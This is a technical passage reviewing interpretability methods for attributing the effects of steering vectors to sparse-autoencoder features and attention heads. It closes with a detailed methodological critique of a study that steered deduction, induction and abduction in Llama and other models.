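The two patches for attention heads also work for a single feature. Returning feature A to its unsteered value during the steered run tests whether the effect needs A's change, and adding only that change to the unsteered run tests whether it is enough by itself. Both runs read the same fixed text. If $h$ and $h'$ are the unsteered and steered residual streams at a token, and $z_j$ and $z_j'$ are the feature's activities there, the two edits are

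$$\text{restore: } h' \rightarrow h' + (z_j - z_j')\,d_j, \qquad \text{insert: } h \rightarrow h + (z_j' - z_j)\,d_j .$$

The experimenter makes the edit at every token and recomputes the later layers. Adding only the difference to the activation leaves the SAE's other features and its reconstruction error unchanged. Replacing the whole activation with the SAE's output would also remove the error, so the result would reflect both the edit and that removal.

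For example, suppose the logit difference is 0.2 without steering and 1.4 with it, a total effect of 1.2. If restoring feature A to its unsteered value lowers the steered logit difference to 1.1, it removes 0.3 of the effect, or 25%. If adding A's change to the unsteered run raises the logit difference from 0.2 to 0.3, that change alone produces about 8% of the effect. Most of A's influence then depends on other things that steering changed.

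Most published experiments set a feature to zero instead. If steering raises feature A from 3.0 to 3.5, setting it to zero removes 3.5, seven times what steering added. A large drop might only mean that the model always uses A on such prompts.

A useful check on the code is to restore every feature and the reconstruction error at every token. The logit difference must then return to exactly 0.2, as long as the vector enters at or before that layer, because everything later is computed from that residual stream. It is also worth running Liu and Deng's control, which pairs each removed feature with another that is active at the same token and has a decoder direction of similar length. This shows how much effect any comparable edit would have.

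Neither edit isolates a feature perfectly, because decoder directions overlap. If the encoder direction of feature B has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with A's decoder direction, inserting one unit of A raises B's pre-activation by 0.6. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that features need less strength to change behaviour when their close neighbours promote the same behaviour. A large effect from inserting A may therefore be partly due to A's neighbours.

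The choice of output measure can also affect the result. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) found that when a feature's effects on the output have a clear structure, they usually spread over several directions, and that the effects of features involved in copying and binding seem to depend on the prompt. A feature's average effect could be close to zero because it helps on some prompts and hurts on others. On a true-or-false test, a feature that simply favours the word "true" would help when the answer is "true" and hurt when it is "false", so it helps to measure "true" minus "false" as well as right minus wrong.

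### Why the shares need not add up to 100%

Suppose that only features A and B matter, and that the experimenter measures every combination of their changes:

| Changes present | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| A only | 0.3 |
| B only | 1.1 |
| Both | 1.4 |

Feature A adds 0.1 by itself and feature B adds 0.9, but together they add 1.2, so 0.2 of the effect requires both. Restoring A removes 25% of the total effect and restoring B removes 92%. These sum to 117% because each restoration also removes the joint 0.2. Inserting only A produces 8% of the total effect and inserting only B produces 75%. These sum to 83% because neither insertion produces the joint 0.2.

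When features are redundant, their shares can add up to much less or much more than 100%. If either change alone were enough to raise the logit difference to 1.4, restoring one feature at a time would remove none of the effect, and inserting one at a time would produce 100% of it for each. A feature that reduces the steering effect has a negative share, so the others can exceed 100%, as happens with attention heads.

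Zhang and Wang give a general formula for the joint effect of two edits, $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$. To second order, it is the sum of their separate effects plus a cross term $\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$, where $H_{ij}$ contains the second derivatives that link them. Fifty features have 1,225 such cross terms, one for each pair. When Guo and colleagues set all the features selected for a task to zero together, interactions made up most of the error in the gradient's prediction for Gemma-2-9B, but not for the three other models they tested.

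It therefore helps to restore features in groups, starting with features that may be parts of one concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that features pointing in a similar direction to a trained probe tended to steer about equally well, so they are good candidates for a group.

### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) avoided testing features one at a time by applying attribution patching, the gradient method already used for attention heads, to SAE features. They worked with Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and treated the features and reconstruction errors of its layers as parts of the model. They estimated each part's effect on the output, kept the parts whose effects were above a threshold, and then did the same for the connections between them.

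Their main test was grammatical agreement, where "The parents" calls for "are" and not "is". To check whether a set of parts $C$ was enough, they fixed everything outside it at its average value and computed

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

Here $m(M)$ is the full model's average preference for one verb form over the other, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference with every part fixed at its average. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Marks and colleagues also disabled parts of the set while leaving the rest of the model intact, and losing just a few eliminated the performance. The circuit they labelled by hand had 86 parts and was less complete, with a faithfulness of only 0.21.

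In a second experiment, researchers edited a classifier meant to distinguish professors from nurses. Its training data had let it rely on gender instead. On balanced data, its output matched the profession 61.9% of the time and the gender 87.4% of the time. After people removed the features they judged irrelevant to the profession, it matched the profession 88.5% of the time and the gender 54.0% of the time. The feature labels were good enough here to choose useful edits, but the change in accuracy, not the labels, confirmed that the edits were useful.

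Later papers changed the target or the setting. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) used the activity of one later feature as the output measure, to find what drives that feature. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) adapted the method to tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. Cheng and colleagues applied attribution patching to steered runs and found that about 10% of the model's connections were enough to recover the effect of a refusal vector.

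### Intervention attribution

Guo and colleagues define the quantity that such gradients estimate and ask whether cheaper statistics could replace it. Let $H$ be the activations at every token after the first, $F(H)$ the model's log-probability for the correct answer, and $\Delta(H)$ the edit. The intervention attribution is

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big],$$

the edit multiplied by the gradient and averaged over prompts. For example, suppose that setting a feature to zero moves the activation by −2 along its direction on one prompt and by −1 on another, and that the slopes of $F$ there are 0.3 and −0.2. The products are −0.6 and 0.2, so the attribution is −0.2.

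To estimate the effect of restoring a feature, the experimenter would use the edit $(z_j - z_j')\,d_j$ at each token and the gradient from the steered run. To estimate the effect of inserting it, they would reverse the edit and use the gradient from the unsteered run. A feature's attribution depends on the edit, so it can be large for steering at the last token and almost zero for removing the feature from the premises.

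### Why activation statistics cannot settle the effect

Researchers usually pick features by correlation, differences between groups, or probe coefficients, all of which are computed from activations and outputs on ordinary prompts. Guo and colleagues prove that these statistics alone don't in general determine the size or even the sign of a feature's attribution.

An example with two prompts shows why. Suppose their activations are (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the model's outputs are 0 and 1. The function $F = x_1$ fits both prompts, but so do $F = x_1 + 5x_2$ and $F = x_1 - 5x_2$, because $x_2$ is zero in both. Every correlation and probe is the same for all three functions, yet an edit that raises $x_2$ by 1 would change the output by 0, 5 or −5, respectively. The general proof also adds a linear term along a direction in which the prompts' activations never vary.

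The proof assumes that functions differing by such a term are all possible, which may not be true of trained networks. In the experiments, prompts with the same task, answer and length came in groups of at most eleven, so each group could vary along at most ten of the hundreds or thousands of dimensions. More than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside those dimensions. More prompts would cover more directions, but the model's gradient gives the slope in the rest directly.

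Ranking features by how much steering changes them doesn't show which ones affect the answer. The steered run shows only how the output responds when all the features change together, so it can't be used to determine how much each one contributes.

### Why a probe and an intervention disagree

A probe can still make a numerical prediction. Guo and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts the output from the activation at the last token, measured along the feature's decoder direction. Multiplying the slope of this line by the average edit gives the probe's prediction, $\rho$. They prove that its gap from the attribution has exactly three parts:

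$$\rho - \alpha = \underbrace{s}_{\text{curvature}} + \underbrace{c}_{\text{omitted variables}} - \underbrace{e}_{\text{edit and slope varying together}} .$$

Their simplest examples each produce one part by itself:

| Activation | Output | Edit | Probe predicts | Attribution | Cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | Curvature |
| $(X, X)$ | $x_2$ | Add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | Omitted variable |
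| 0 or 2 | $x^2/4$ | Set to zero | −0.5 | −1 | Edit and slope vary together |

With $x^3$, the straight line through the two observed points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. Guo and colleagues call this part the Stein residual.

In the case $H = (X, X)$, the two coordinates are always equal on natural prompts. The output depends only on the second, but a probe that reads the first fits perfectly and predicts that adding 1 to it will raise the output by 1. This edit doesn't change the second coordinate, so the output stays the same. Similarly, in logic problems, a feature for the word "therefore" and a feature for a completed inference might be active on the same tokens. If only the inference feature affects the answer, a probe could still attribute the answer to the "therefore" feature.

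The third part arises when the edit is largest where the model is most sensitive. In the example, setting the activation to zero changes it by 0 where the slope is 0 and by −2 where the slope is 1. The average product is −1, but the average edit times the average slope is only −0.5. This difference matters for rarely active features, because removing them changes nothing on most prompts and a lot on a few. In this example, however, setting the activation to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts, an average change of −0.5. The probe therefore gives the correct effect for the whole edit, and the gradient attribution overstates it by a factor of two.

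### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues compared the two predictions in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a public SAE at one layer. They used eleven tasks:

- five on facts, including capitals, languages, birthplaces and occupations
- antonyms and the last letters of words
- continuing a pattern from examples, and naming the person who receives an object
- addition and two-digit subtraction

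The results support the method for features of any kind, but they do not show which features take part in deduction, because none of the tasks was formal logic.

The researchers chose features on 7,063 prompts and tested them on 1,755 others, comparing only prompts with the same task, answer and length. This matching mattered because, in a probe fitted to all the prompts of a task, typically 63–82% of the coefficient reflected differences in prompt length and answer.

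| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution relative to probe coefficient (median) | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Correct sign, gradient prediction | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Correct sign, probe prediction | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Correlation of gradient prediction with real effect | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

The first row covers steering along the selected features' directions, and the other rows cover setting single features to zero. The attributions were only 2.8 to 4.6% as large as the probe coefficients. Noise in the coefficients could produce such a gap, so Guo and colleagues simulated 20,000 datasets for each model in which only noise could cause one. The gap in every simulated dataset was smaller than in the real data. The Llama figure is the least certain, because it comes from only 23 combinations of feature and task.

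Part of the gap in sign accuracy (91–97% against 17–35%) arises because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong, and their probe predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive at the last token. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about 30–37% of the selected features had a noticeable attribution but almost no change predicted by the probe, nearly always because the feature was inactive at that token. Probes that averaged over all tokens largely removed this problem, but they still overestimated the effects and had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16–54% of cases.

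The probe's limitation is serious for reasoning because the premises come long before the answer. The correlations also show that the sign of an effect is easier to predict than its size. In the two Gemma models, the gradient would be a rough guide to which feature matters most.

### Where the gradient estimate fails

A gradient necessarily predicts the effects of very small edits well. Guo and colleagues steered along 380 feature directions by a quarter of a standard deviation, which typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. The attribution matched the real effect almost perfectly in all 380 cases. This confirms that the calculation is correct, but most people would steer by larger amounts.

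The researchers also ran a more informative test with larger steps, steering by multiples of each feature's maximum activation. They counted the attribution as failing when the real effect per unit of steering differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size. At one maximum activation, it failed for 4–24% of the features chosen by their importance method and 7–15% of those chosen by probe coefficient, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, it failed for 65–74% and 39–60%, respectively. The attribution was still closer to the real effect than the probe in at least 95% of cases, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy because the probe was so far off.

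Attribution also ranks features less accurately as the changes get larger. At one standard deviation, it identified the feature with the strongest response in all 28 combinations of model and task that had at least two selected features. It did so in 16 at one maximum activation and in 5 at five times the maximum. Guessing would succeed in about 3.

A steering vector may move each feature by less than its maximum, but it moves many features at once, so the gradient can change as the steering strength increases even if each edit is small. Averaging the gradient over several steering strengths, as for attention heads, should help. Marks and colleagues found that the simple gradient was accurate for most SAE features but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, and that averaging over ten points largely corrected the error.

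Zhang and Wang's second-order correction is another option. In GPT-2, correcting only the components that their reliability score flagged gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the computation. They warn that an SAE's encoder adds another source of curvature. Experimenters can avoid this by computing the edit first and then adding it to the residual stream, as Guo and colleagues do, because the encoder then affects only the size of the edit.

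Gradients are still a good way to draw up a shortlist. Guo and colleagues used some prompts to choose sets of up to ten features, then zeroed those features on other prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task that had enough features, sets chosen by attribution changed the answer's log-probability more than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. They also had a larger effect than sets chosen by the importance method in 23 of the 28, but a smaller average effect in Gemma-2-2B. Guo and colleagues leave open whether the features are necessary or sufficient, which a large attribution doesn't show. Researchers still have to restore and insert the shortlisted features one by one, and then in groups.

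### Features that detect and features that act

Some features mainly respond to what is in the text, while others mainly change what the model writes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both roles in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each feature, they multiplied its decoder direction by the model's output matrix to find the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the fraction of the feature's most activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they strongly amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much the probability of the listed tokens rose.

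Features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Steering with it at medium strength had no clear effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength produced fluent sentences about hair. Labels based on activations would make both features look equally suitable for steering.

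Arad and colleagues report that filtering features by output score made SAE steering two to three times better on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods. Filtering accounts for only part of that gain, since their unfiltered features already scored 0.293 at layer 20, compared with 0.191 in the original benchmark. Filtering raised the score to 0.546 at layer 20, but only from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Plain prompting scored higher, at about 1.07.

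Input scores were high in the first half of the network and output scores in the last third. In the middle layers, where researchers usually add reasoning vectors, both were low. A feature there may still affect the answer despite a low output score, because the score only counts the tokens that the feature promotes directly. For example, a feature could determine which premise the model retrieves next and still score zero.

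Liu and Deng tested the features that their weight-based scores had linked to the next layer's attention by setting them to zero on the prompts that activated them most. The effect on attention was typically 43 to 2,161 times as large as for matched controls when the features change a token's query, and 9 to 37 times as large when they attract attention. In a similar test, removing features tied to a clear group of output tokens changed the top token's score by 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

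In Llama-3.1-8B, the model Wang and Lei steered, features that recognise particular input tokens were common in the early layers, and features that predict particular output tokens were common in the late ones. Around layer 11 of 32, fewer than 1% of features passed the test for either type. So a layer 14 feature with a label such as "logical conclusions" is unlikely to work simply by promoting a word like "therefore". If it affects the answer, it probably does so through later attention heads and MLPs. Restoring the feature and measuring the final logit difference would capture these indirect effects.

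## A worked case: steering deduction, induction and abduction

Wang and Lei applied most of the steps described so far to reasoning vectors. They built one vector each for deduction, induction and abduction, measured how each one changed a model's scores, compared SAE features and patched attention heads. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, though most of their analysis concerns Llama.

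### Building the vectors

A computer program generates the deduction questions. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it combines up to seven standard argument steps and fills them with sentences picked at random from a database, so general knowledge is little help. For example, one paragraph states that either relics are artifacts or dogs can bark, and that fertilizers contain phosphorus in both cases, so the statement "Fertilizers contain phosphorus" is true. The abduction questions, from ART, are closer to everyday life. *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) quotes one in which Brad gazes into a fountain and then walks away whistling, and the model has to decide whether he wished on a shooting star or with a penny.

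Wang and Lei ran each training question with two prompts. For deduction, the strong prompt lists seven forms of argument, such as modus ponens (if p then q; p; therefore q), and asks for a brief reasoning process before the answer. The weak prompt does neither. They kept the questions the model got right with the strong prompt and wrong with the weak one, and averaged the layer 13 activations over every token of each answer. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish the strong-prompt activations from the weak-prompt ones and used its weights as the steering vector, which they added at every generated token during testing.

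The two groups therefore differ in their prompts and answer style as well as in whether the answers are right. A probe could separate the deduction groups just by detecting that the model is writing out steps. Steering with the probe's weights might then make the model write more steps, which could easily improve its answers even though the vector wouldn't represent deduction. This is less of a problem for abduction, where both prompts ask for a brief explanation.

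Two more vectors would help separate these causes. The first would compare right and wrong answers to the strong prompt, which holds the instructions constant. The second would compare the strong and weak prompts on questions the model gets right with both. If the second vector raised accuracy as much as the original, the improvement would come mainly from the instructions.

Some evidence suggests that correctness alone makes a poor steering vector. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 3 million parameters to solve number puzzles by writing out each attempt and backtracking when it got stuck. All the prompts had the same format, so differences in instructions couldn't affect a probe for correctness. Near the end of a solution, a probe gave a successful attempt a higher score than a failed one about 94% of the time.

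Steering hardly helped. With mean-difference vectors in selected attention heads, five of 256 answers changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. With probe weights in all 22 heads, three answers improved and seven got worse. The vectors also changed the length of the answers and how often a program could read them. These results make the contrast between Wang and Lei's prompts a more likely source of the improvement, but they don't refute Wang and Lei, because a tiny model trained on one kind of puzzle may behave quite differently from Llama.

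### Why near-zero cosines are weak evidence

The three original vectors had cosine similarities close to zero. Wang and Lei conclude that the models represent the three kinds of reasoning in largely separate directions. They contrast this with evidence that the three interact in people.

Unrelated or noisy vectors would also have near-zero cosines. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. The induction probe is especially likely to be noisy because DEER has only 438 training questions, which can supply at most 876 averaged activations. With so few points in 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can separate almost any two groups, even with randomly assigned labels, and many different weight vectors will do it equally well.

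Two vectors for the same property can also be almost perpendicular. Nwadike and colleagues built three vectors for correct answers, one from probe weights, one from a mean difference and one by direct optimisation. In the residual stream, the optimised vector was hardly any closer to the plane spanned by the other two than a random vector would be.

Wang and Lei could check this by training two deduction probes on separate halves of the data and measuring the cosine between them. If it were 0.8, a cosine near zero between deduction and induction would be good evidence of separate directions, but if it were 0.05, the same result would be very weak evidence.

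### Refining the vectors

Wang and Lei then retrained the three vectors together, so that each could take something from the others. Their loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_r \mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}^{(r)} \;-\; \lambda_{\text{com}} \sum_{r \neq s} \cos(\theta_r, \theta_s) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{sub}} \sum_r \big\lVert (I - U_r U_r^\top)\,\theta_r \big\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $\theta_r$ is the vector for one kind of reasoning, and $r$ and $s$ each run over all three kinds. The first part trains each vector to separate successful from failed answers, as before. The second part pushes the vectors toward similar directions, but it would be lowest if all three were parallel.

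The third part, the subspace constraint, is meant to prevent that. For each kind of reasoning, Wang and Lei selected SAE features that were more active in successful answers and converted the features' decoder directions into perpendicular directions, the columns of $U_r$. The matrix $I - U_r U_r^\top$ extracts the part of the vector that lies outside the space these columns span, and the loss penalises the squared length of that part. For example, if the vector is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the subspace consists of the first three dimensions, the part outside is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the penalty before weighting is 1.

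In this example, the subspace contains 75% of the vector's squared length, and the real constraint is about as loose. Wang and Lei used 3,000 features for each kind of reasoning. If the features' decoder directions are linearly independent, they span 3,000 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, and a random vector would have 73% of its squared length inside the subspace on average. GPT-OSS-20B's residual stream has only 2,880 dimensions, so the same number of features could span all of it, and the penalty would then be zero for every vector.

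The selection is also less strict than it sounds. The Llama SAE has 32,768 features, eight times the number of residual stream dimensions. Keeping the 10% that best distinguish successful from failed answers leaves about 3,277, and keeping the 3,000 most active of those removes only about 277.

Refining the deduction vector raised Llama's accuracy from 55.22% to 56.46%, but refinement lowered accuracy when either the reward for similarity or the subspace constraint was removed from the loss. Accuracy was 53.65% without the reward and 51.88% without the constraint. Abduction shows the same pattern, with accuracy rising from 39.19% to 40.95% under the full loss and falling to 37.62% and 38.86% with one part missing.

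Wang and Lei take these drops as evidence that both parts are necessary. However, reducing the weight of the subspace constraint to a tenth of its usual value seems to make little difference. Across nine combinations of weights, including that reduction, deduction scores had a standard deviation of 0.85 points. Removing the constraint lowers the score by 4.58 points, so it is odd that weakening it this much has so little effect. Repeating the refinement with 3,000 random directions in place of the SAE features would test whether the features matter or whether any penalty of this kind would work.

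### What happened to the scores

Wang and Lei tested each vector on the kind of task it was meant for. The table gives Llama's scores when it always chose the most probable token, with averages over five sampled answers in brackets.

| | Deduction (accuracy, %) | Induction (METEOR) | Abduction (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.95 (47.45) | 26.36 (24.25) | 32.27 (39.01) |
| Original vector | 55.22 (49.90) | 27.13 (24.48) | 39.19 (39.10) |
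| Refined vector | 56.46 (51.36) | 27.55 (24.78) | 40.95 (42.07) |

The best feature of the results is their consistency. Three models, three tasks and two ways of choosing tokens give 18 comparisons. In all 18, the original vector beat the unsteered model and the refined vector beat the original. These comparisons are not independent, because the greedy and sampled results share vectors and questions, but noise alone would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern.

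Many of the differences are small, however. On the 1,050 JustLogic test questions, refinement improved Llama's greedy score by 1.24 points, or about 13 questions. If the two vectors led to different results on 200 questions, a net difference of 13 could easily be chance. Wang and Lei call the gains modest and attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks. They present the vectors mainly as a way to control and analyse representations related to reasoning, which is a more limited claim than saying that the model has become better at logic.

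The induction scores are the hardest to interpret. Wang and Lei compared each of the last three sentences of an answer with the reference rule and kept the best METEOR score. A steering vector could therefore raise the score by making the model restate its rule in several ways, one of which resembles the reference.

### Gains without better reasoning

Llama's unsteered score on ART, 32.27%, is suspiciously low, since each question has two options and guessing should give about 50%. With roughly 1,500 questions, the gap is too large to be due to chance. Llama stayed below 50% even with the refined vector. GPT-OSS-20B also scored below 50% before steering, at 45.09%.

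Other results suggest that Llama models can do this task. The dataset's own paper, *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), reported 68.9% for its best model and 91.4% for people. *Abductive Computational Systems* (2025) reports 86.2% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and no examples in the prompt. In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 models without instruction tuning, including the 8-billion-parameter model, on ART and four other datasets. Without examples in the prompt, the models did rather poorly on every dataset except ART.

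The scoring program may have misread many of the answers in Wang and Lei's experiment. If it could read half of the answers and 64.5% of those were right, the score would be 32.3%. If steering then raised the readable share to 63.5%, the score would rise to 41.0%, even if the model chose no better than before. Sampling without any vector raised the score to 39.01%, almost the same as the original vector achieved with greedy decoding. Adding that vector to the sampled runs raised the score by only 0.09 points more. A problem with the form of the greedy answers would explain this better than a lack of abductive reasoning.

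Madaan and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the option letters. Applying the same method after the steered model has written its explanation would show whether the vector improves the choice itself.

Wang and Lei left out answers too incomplete to contain a choice, which makes the low ART score even harder to explain and could also affect the deduction scores. The unsteered score of 48.95% corresponds to 514 right answers out of 1,050, but no whole number of right answers out of 1,050 gives 55.22% or 56.46%, so the steered scores probably cover fewer questions. If steering made the model leave 50 questions unfinished and it got 552 of the other 1,000 right, it would score 55.2% despite answering only 52.6% of all the questions correctly. Counting unfinished answers as wrong, or comparing only the questions that both runs finished, would remove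 this uncertainty.

The deduction gain is similar to what a better prompt can achieve. Wang and Lei report 48.95% without steering and 56.46% with the refined vector. Chen and colleagues tested Llama3-8B-Instruct, a slightly older model, on JustLogic, where it scored 49.8% without examples and 57.8% with three worked examples in the prompt. Wang and Lei's strong prompt is almost the same as Chen and colleagues' standard instructions, but Wang and Lei don't report its accuracy or say which prompt they used when testing the vectors. If they used the weak prompt, steering may only have restored the accuracy that the strong prompt would have provided.

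JustLogic questions can also often be answered without reasoning. When the right answer is "true" or "false", the statement or its opposite always follows from the paragraph, so the statement's wording nearly always appears there. When the answer is "uncertain", the statement comes from outside the argument. Chen and colleagues wrote a rule that looks for this overlap and for phrases that signal negation. It scored 71.8%, well above all of Wang and Lei's results.

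The older Llama model scored 55.1% on questions that a stronger version of the rule gets wrong, only 2.7 points below its overall score, so it didn't seem to depend much on this shortcut. A steered model might use it more. Wang and Lei's gains would be easy to recalculate on those questions, and separately for each of the three answers. An improvement only on questions whose answer is "uncertain" would suggest that steering made the model better at noticing unfamiliar sentences.

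### Transfer to arithmetic and missing controls

Wang and Lei also tried the vectors on GSM8K, where the answer is a number. The unsteered model got 76.26% of these problems right:

| Vector | Deduction | Induction | Abduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.31% | 77.75% | 78.24% |
| Refined | 79.37% | 78.33% | 78.62% |

This is evidence that the vectors do more than fit the model to the answer format of their own datasets, but it also makes them look less specific. The original vectors' scores on GSM8K differ by at most 0.56 points, or about seven of the 1,319 test problems. Although the three vectors are almost perpendicular, they may all have the same general effect, such as making the model work more carefully or write out more steps.

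A table showing how each vector affects each task would help to settle this. If the deduction vector improved JustLogic by six points and ART by one, while the abduction vector did the reverse, it would be reasonable to call them vectors for different kinds of reasoning. Wang and Lei acknowledge that they didn't study transfer between their datasets. Even much more elaborate training often produces general improvement. Salimi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train four models on abduction, and every model also improved on every non-abductive control task.

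Wang and Lei don't report a test with random vectors either. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) includes this control for reasoning vectors transferred from language models to models that also process images, and the reasoning vectors outperformed the random ones. One model averaged 66.6% without steering, 68.3% with the reasoning vectors and 66.4% with random vectors of the same length.

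Learned directions don't always outperform random ones so clearly. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) tested models on GSM8K problems without task-specific instructions in the prompt. In one set-up, a learned direction raised accuracy by 52 points, and two kinds of random direction raised it by 50 and 48.5. In another, the learned direction raised it by 18 points and the random ones by almost nothing. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found that random noise could make a model write "Wait" more often and reconsider its work, though a vector built for that purpose had a much larger effect. It also compared that vector with vectors taken from deductive steps and from text that sets up a problem. Vectors from other kinds of reasoning text are a stricter control than noise, and Wang and Lei could easily use them too.

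### The features that changed

Wang and Lei compared the features of the refined and original vectors at layer 14. Two of the five features that refinement boosted most for deduction (26702 and 19221) had descriptions similar to those of two leading features from the original induction and abduction runs (28336 and 25642). They infer that deduction had acquired useful features from the other kinds of reasoning.

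This comparison leaves out the unsteered model, so it can't show what steering did to these features. Suppose a feature averages 3.0 without steering, 1.0 with the original vector and 2.0 with the refined one. The comparison would count it as boosted by 1.0, although both vectors suppress it. Averages from the unsteered run, which Wang and Lei collected for their overlap scores, would reveal such cases.

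The method also builds in some sharing of features, because the loss is lower when the deduction vector points towards the induction and abduction vectors. Features associated with those two should therefore become more active. Finding such features confirms that the training had an effect inside the model, but not that the model uses induction when it deduces. Features with similar descriptions may also have different effects, and Wang and Lei didn't restore or insert any of these features to see whether the answer changed.

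Wang and Lei used SAEs from the public Llama Scope collection both to refine the vectors and to interpret the result. The refinement used activations from layer 13 and the later analysis used the SAE for layer 14, so the two steps may have used different dictionaries, but adjacent layers have similar residual streams, and SAEs from one collection are likely to divide them up in similar ways. The constraint pushes each vector towards a chosen set of decoder directions, which makes it more likely that an SAE of the same kind will decompose the vector into reasoning features. An SAE from a different collection would provide a more independent description.

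The overlap scores cover the model without steering, with the original vectors, and with the refined vectors. Between deduction and induction, overlap rose from 0.600 without steering to 0.655 with the refined vectors. Between deduction and abduction, it fell from 0.474 without steering to 0.457 with the original vectors and 0.425 with the refined ones. Between induction and abduction, it stayed at 0.441 with the original vectors and fell to 0.414 with the refined ones. Wang and Lei think this is because deduction and induction both involve reasoning from evidence, while abduction involves looking for an explanation.

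Most of this pattern was present before steering. The unsteered scores for the two pairs that include deduction differed by 0.126, while no score changed by more than 0.055 with steering. Each kind of reasoning also has its own dataset, so the scores compare arguments about unrelated facts with general rules and short stories. Differences in subject, length and answer format could account for much of the gap, and steering could change the overlap by changing the answers' length or format.

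Abduction's move away from the other two also needs explaining, because refinement rewards all three vectors for becoming more alike. Wang and Lei suggest that a model can share individual features while its overall pattern of activity becomes more distinct. This is possible, but a random vector might shift these scores just as much. Running all three vectors on the same fixed text, and comparing only the changes from the unsteered model, would remove the differences between datasets.

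### The heads and phrases that changed

Wang and Lei patched each attention head from layer 14 to the last layer (576 heads in Llama) by replacing its output in the steered run with its output from the unsteered run. For deduction and abduction, they measured the change in the logit difference for the answer. Induction has no single answer token, so they measured how far the final hidden state moved. This distance doesn't show whether the answer got better or worse.

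Head 29 in layer 27 had a large effect for abduction, and head 24 in layer 17 had a large effect for induction, with both the original and the refined vectors. After refinement, the layer 17 head also became important for deduction. Head 14 in layer 31 stood out in all three tasks, and Wang and Lei suggest that it helps with reasoning in general. But layer 31 is Llama's last layer, where heads act almost directly on the next token, so this head might just help to produce the expected form of answer. Patching it on questions that need no reasoning would test this.

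A more serious uncertainty is how the two runs line up. Wang and Lei inserted the stored activations at each generation step, but once the steered model writes a different word, step 20 may be "premises" in one output and "therefore" in the other. The patch then replaces the head's activation for one word with its activation for another, so the measured effect includes the difference in wording. If the unsteered output ends after 60 tokens and the steered one after 90, there is nothing to insert for the last 30 steps, which usually include the final answer. Wang and Lei don't describe how they handled either case. Unless they used fixed text, these results are better treated as a list of heads to retest than as an explanation of how the vectors work.

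Their analysis of phrases avoids this problem, because it calculates the probability of the same text with and without the vector. For each token $v_i$, the shift is

$$\Delta_i = \log P_{\text{steered}}(v_i \mid v_{<i}) - \log P_{\text{unsteered}}(v_i \mid v_{<i}) ,$$

where $v_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. Wang and Lei then looked for the run of up to five tokens with the largest total shift. If five tokens have shifts of −0.2, 1.1, 0.6, −0.5 and 0.2, the best run consists of the second and third, with a total of 1.7.

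The deduction vector mostly raised the probability of connectives such as "since" and "therefore" and of phrases that introduce a conclusion. The induction vector raised the probability of statements about quantities and categories, and the abduction vector that of phrases such as "more plausible" and "likely". Wang and Lei describe these as linguistic cues associated with each kind of reasoning, and these patterns are good evidence that the vectors are not arbitrary.

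But some of the phrases could simply reflect the wording of the task. In both ART prompts, the question is which hypothesis is "more plausible", so a vector that helps the model follow the question would raise the probability of those words. Adding the phrases directly to the model's answer could also be a simpler alternative to steering. Single opening words reproduced most of the gain from one of Sinii and colleagues' vectors. Similarly, starting the unsteered model's answer with "Since the premises state that" would show how much of the deduction gain comes from the opening alone.

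## Other evidence for features of logic and reasoning

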